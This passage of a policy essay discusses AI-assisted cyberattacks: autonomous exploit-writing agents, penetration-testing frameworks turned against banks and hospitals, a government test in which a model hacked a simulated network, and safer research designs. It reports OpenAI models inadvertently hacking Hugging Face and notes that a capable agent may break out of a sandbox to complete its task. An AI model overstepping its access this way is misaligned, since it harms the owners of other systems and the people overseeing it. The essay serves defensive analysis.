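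The May report contains signs of a real loop. Some hackers were using AI agents alongside deliberately vulnerable test systems, which suggested to Google that they wanted to make AI-generated attacks more reliable before using them. So these hackers were already working on the reliability problem that opponents of publication worry about.

By September, CyberInsider had reported that Google had found criminals and state-backed hackers building systems of agents that could troubleshoot their own failures. In under six hours, one criminal used such a system to build and launch a large operation to steal login details. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

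That changed in November 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that Google had found exploit_agent, a system connected to several commercial and locally run models, on an exposed server. The system compares web applications before and after a patch, infers the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it without human involvement. A comment in its configuration file described it as a "pilot", but the server also held data stolen from victims. Because the server held conventional hacking scripts too, the data alone does not show which thefts the agents carried out.

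Attackers have also adopted penetration-testing frameworks, which were built to help security teams attack their own systems with permission. In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these frameworks, ARTEX, against banks, governments, hospitals and other organisations since at least August (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Such frameworks can exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics based on feedback from the target's system.

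ARTEX is the clearest evidence here against publishing complete attack pipelines. It doesn't show how many of these attacks would have happened anyway, and at least one group linked to China was building its own framework. For now, these tools also leave obvious traces that help defenders catch them.

Speed matters because defenders need time to install patches. In late August, attackers exploited two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software before the flaws were publicly disclosed. Security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of disclosure. Riley reports that a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations four days after disclosure.

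If half of all affected organisations install a patch within 30 days, and half of the remainder do so in each 30 days after that, the share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/30). That is 91% on day four and 50% on day 30, so an attacker who is ready on day four instead of day 30 finds almost twice as many vulnerable targets. A defender with an equally good loop can write a patch sooner, but still has to check that the program works as before and persuade people to install the patch.

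Otto also reports that attackers exploited 22 previously unknown flaws in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. This increase is consistent with attackers using AI but does not prove that they did. All these findings depend on what Google's investigators, clients and products can observe. Hackers who run a model on their own machines and clean up its output are harder to find, so actual use could be greater.

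### Limits on access to models

The strongest models can now do far more than write small malicious tools. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with a reviewed security design and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

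The network had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do or how well those safeguards resist people who try to get round them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

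Companies can restrict who uses such abilities. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Vetting users makes sense for exploits because a legitimate request can look the same as a criminal one. But small projects may struggle to qualify, even though they often need the most help.

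How well access rules work also depends on who can get an account and how they use it. Google's May report described hackers who use resellers and automated registration to get premium access to models anonymously. A vetting programme can make this harder by checking identities, but it must also detect stolen accounts and approved users who misuse their access.

Companies also restrict what they publish about their models' discoveries. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for cryptography that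 can withstand quantum computers.

According to Lü (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the companies restricted access to the findings, strengthened the security of their advanced models, and did not disclose the methods or the dates of discovery. They did announce that the weaknesses exist and urged a faster move to the new standards. They now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule. Hu and colleagues also published a warning but withheld the means of attack.

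In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published details of two attacks that its Claude Mythos Preview model helped to find. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other affected a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use. The different treatment is reasonable because withholding a method protects people only if they still rely on the system it breaks.

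But other researchers can learn from even a bare announcement that there is something to find. The joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research, so secrecy can only give defenders time to replace weak systems. The statement also defends testing models before release on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders more time.

### What open-weight models change

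Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, so its developer cannot close a user's account, monitor requests or recall copies. MalTool's main experiments and MalSkillBench's pipeline used open models with weakened or removed safety training, and exploit_agent could use locally run models.

Safety training alone did little to slow MalTool. Safety-trained models needed an average of 2.9 attempts per accepted tool, compared with 2.5 for models with this training weakened or removed.

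Access limits can still be useful. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, which takes little compute for a small program, but one that succeeds once in a million attempts is useless to most attackers, even with a perfect verifier. Restricting the best models therefore does little to prevent simple malicious tools but could matter a great deal for attacks as hard as the one on Zero Energy.

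If open models reach a given ability some months after closed ones, restrictions on closed models give defenders roughly that long to prepare. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to get ready for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The signatories argue that AI makes sophisticated attacks cheaper and easier to carry out. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they expect more attacks, and more complicated ones, but also say that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Some signatories have a commercial interest in the warning because they sell the models and security services that organisations would need, but Google's evidence and the Zero Energy result support its urgency.

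### Safer research designs

Researchers can also reduce the danger of the experiment itself by taking precautions to protect other people while the code runs and to limit what anyone could do with it later.

| Design | Danger that it reduces | What it cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Loss or theft of real information during a test | How the code behaves with real, disorganised data |
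| Local endpoints, which stand in for outside servers | Contact with other people's systems | Delays and defences on real networks |
| Inert samples, with the harmful step removed | Harm from running a released sample | Whether a detector recognises the missing step |
| Games such as Core War | Use of the programs outside the game | Real software and real detectors |
| Numerical representations such as Phantomware's | Reuse, because no program exists | Source-code scanners and sandboxes |

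Hu and colleagues' sandbox used synthetic data and local endpoints, which protected outsiders during the experiment while letting the verifier observe each effect. These measures offer less protection once the samples are released, because the samples contain working malicious logic. The restrictions on access are therefore still useful.

Inert samples are safer to share but harder to interpret. If a researcher removes the step that sends out stolen data, a scanner that passes the program may be right to pass it. A planted secret, like those in Ulysses and GraftyVul, often works better because it can confirm a real effect without exposing anyone's information. But the exploit still works and may need its own restrictions.

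Isolation also has to contain the model that generates the code. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A sandbox designed for a small malicious program may not contain a capable agent looking for a way to complete its task.

Games and numerical representations offer the strongest protection, but neither can measure how many real malicious tools a scanner would miss. To measure this, a trusted organisation could keep the samples on its own isolated machines, run detectors that developers submit, and return each detector's error rates for each behaviour. It would need to limit the number of submissions, because a developer with unlimited attempts could tune a detector to the hidden test.
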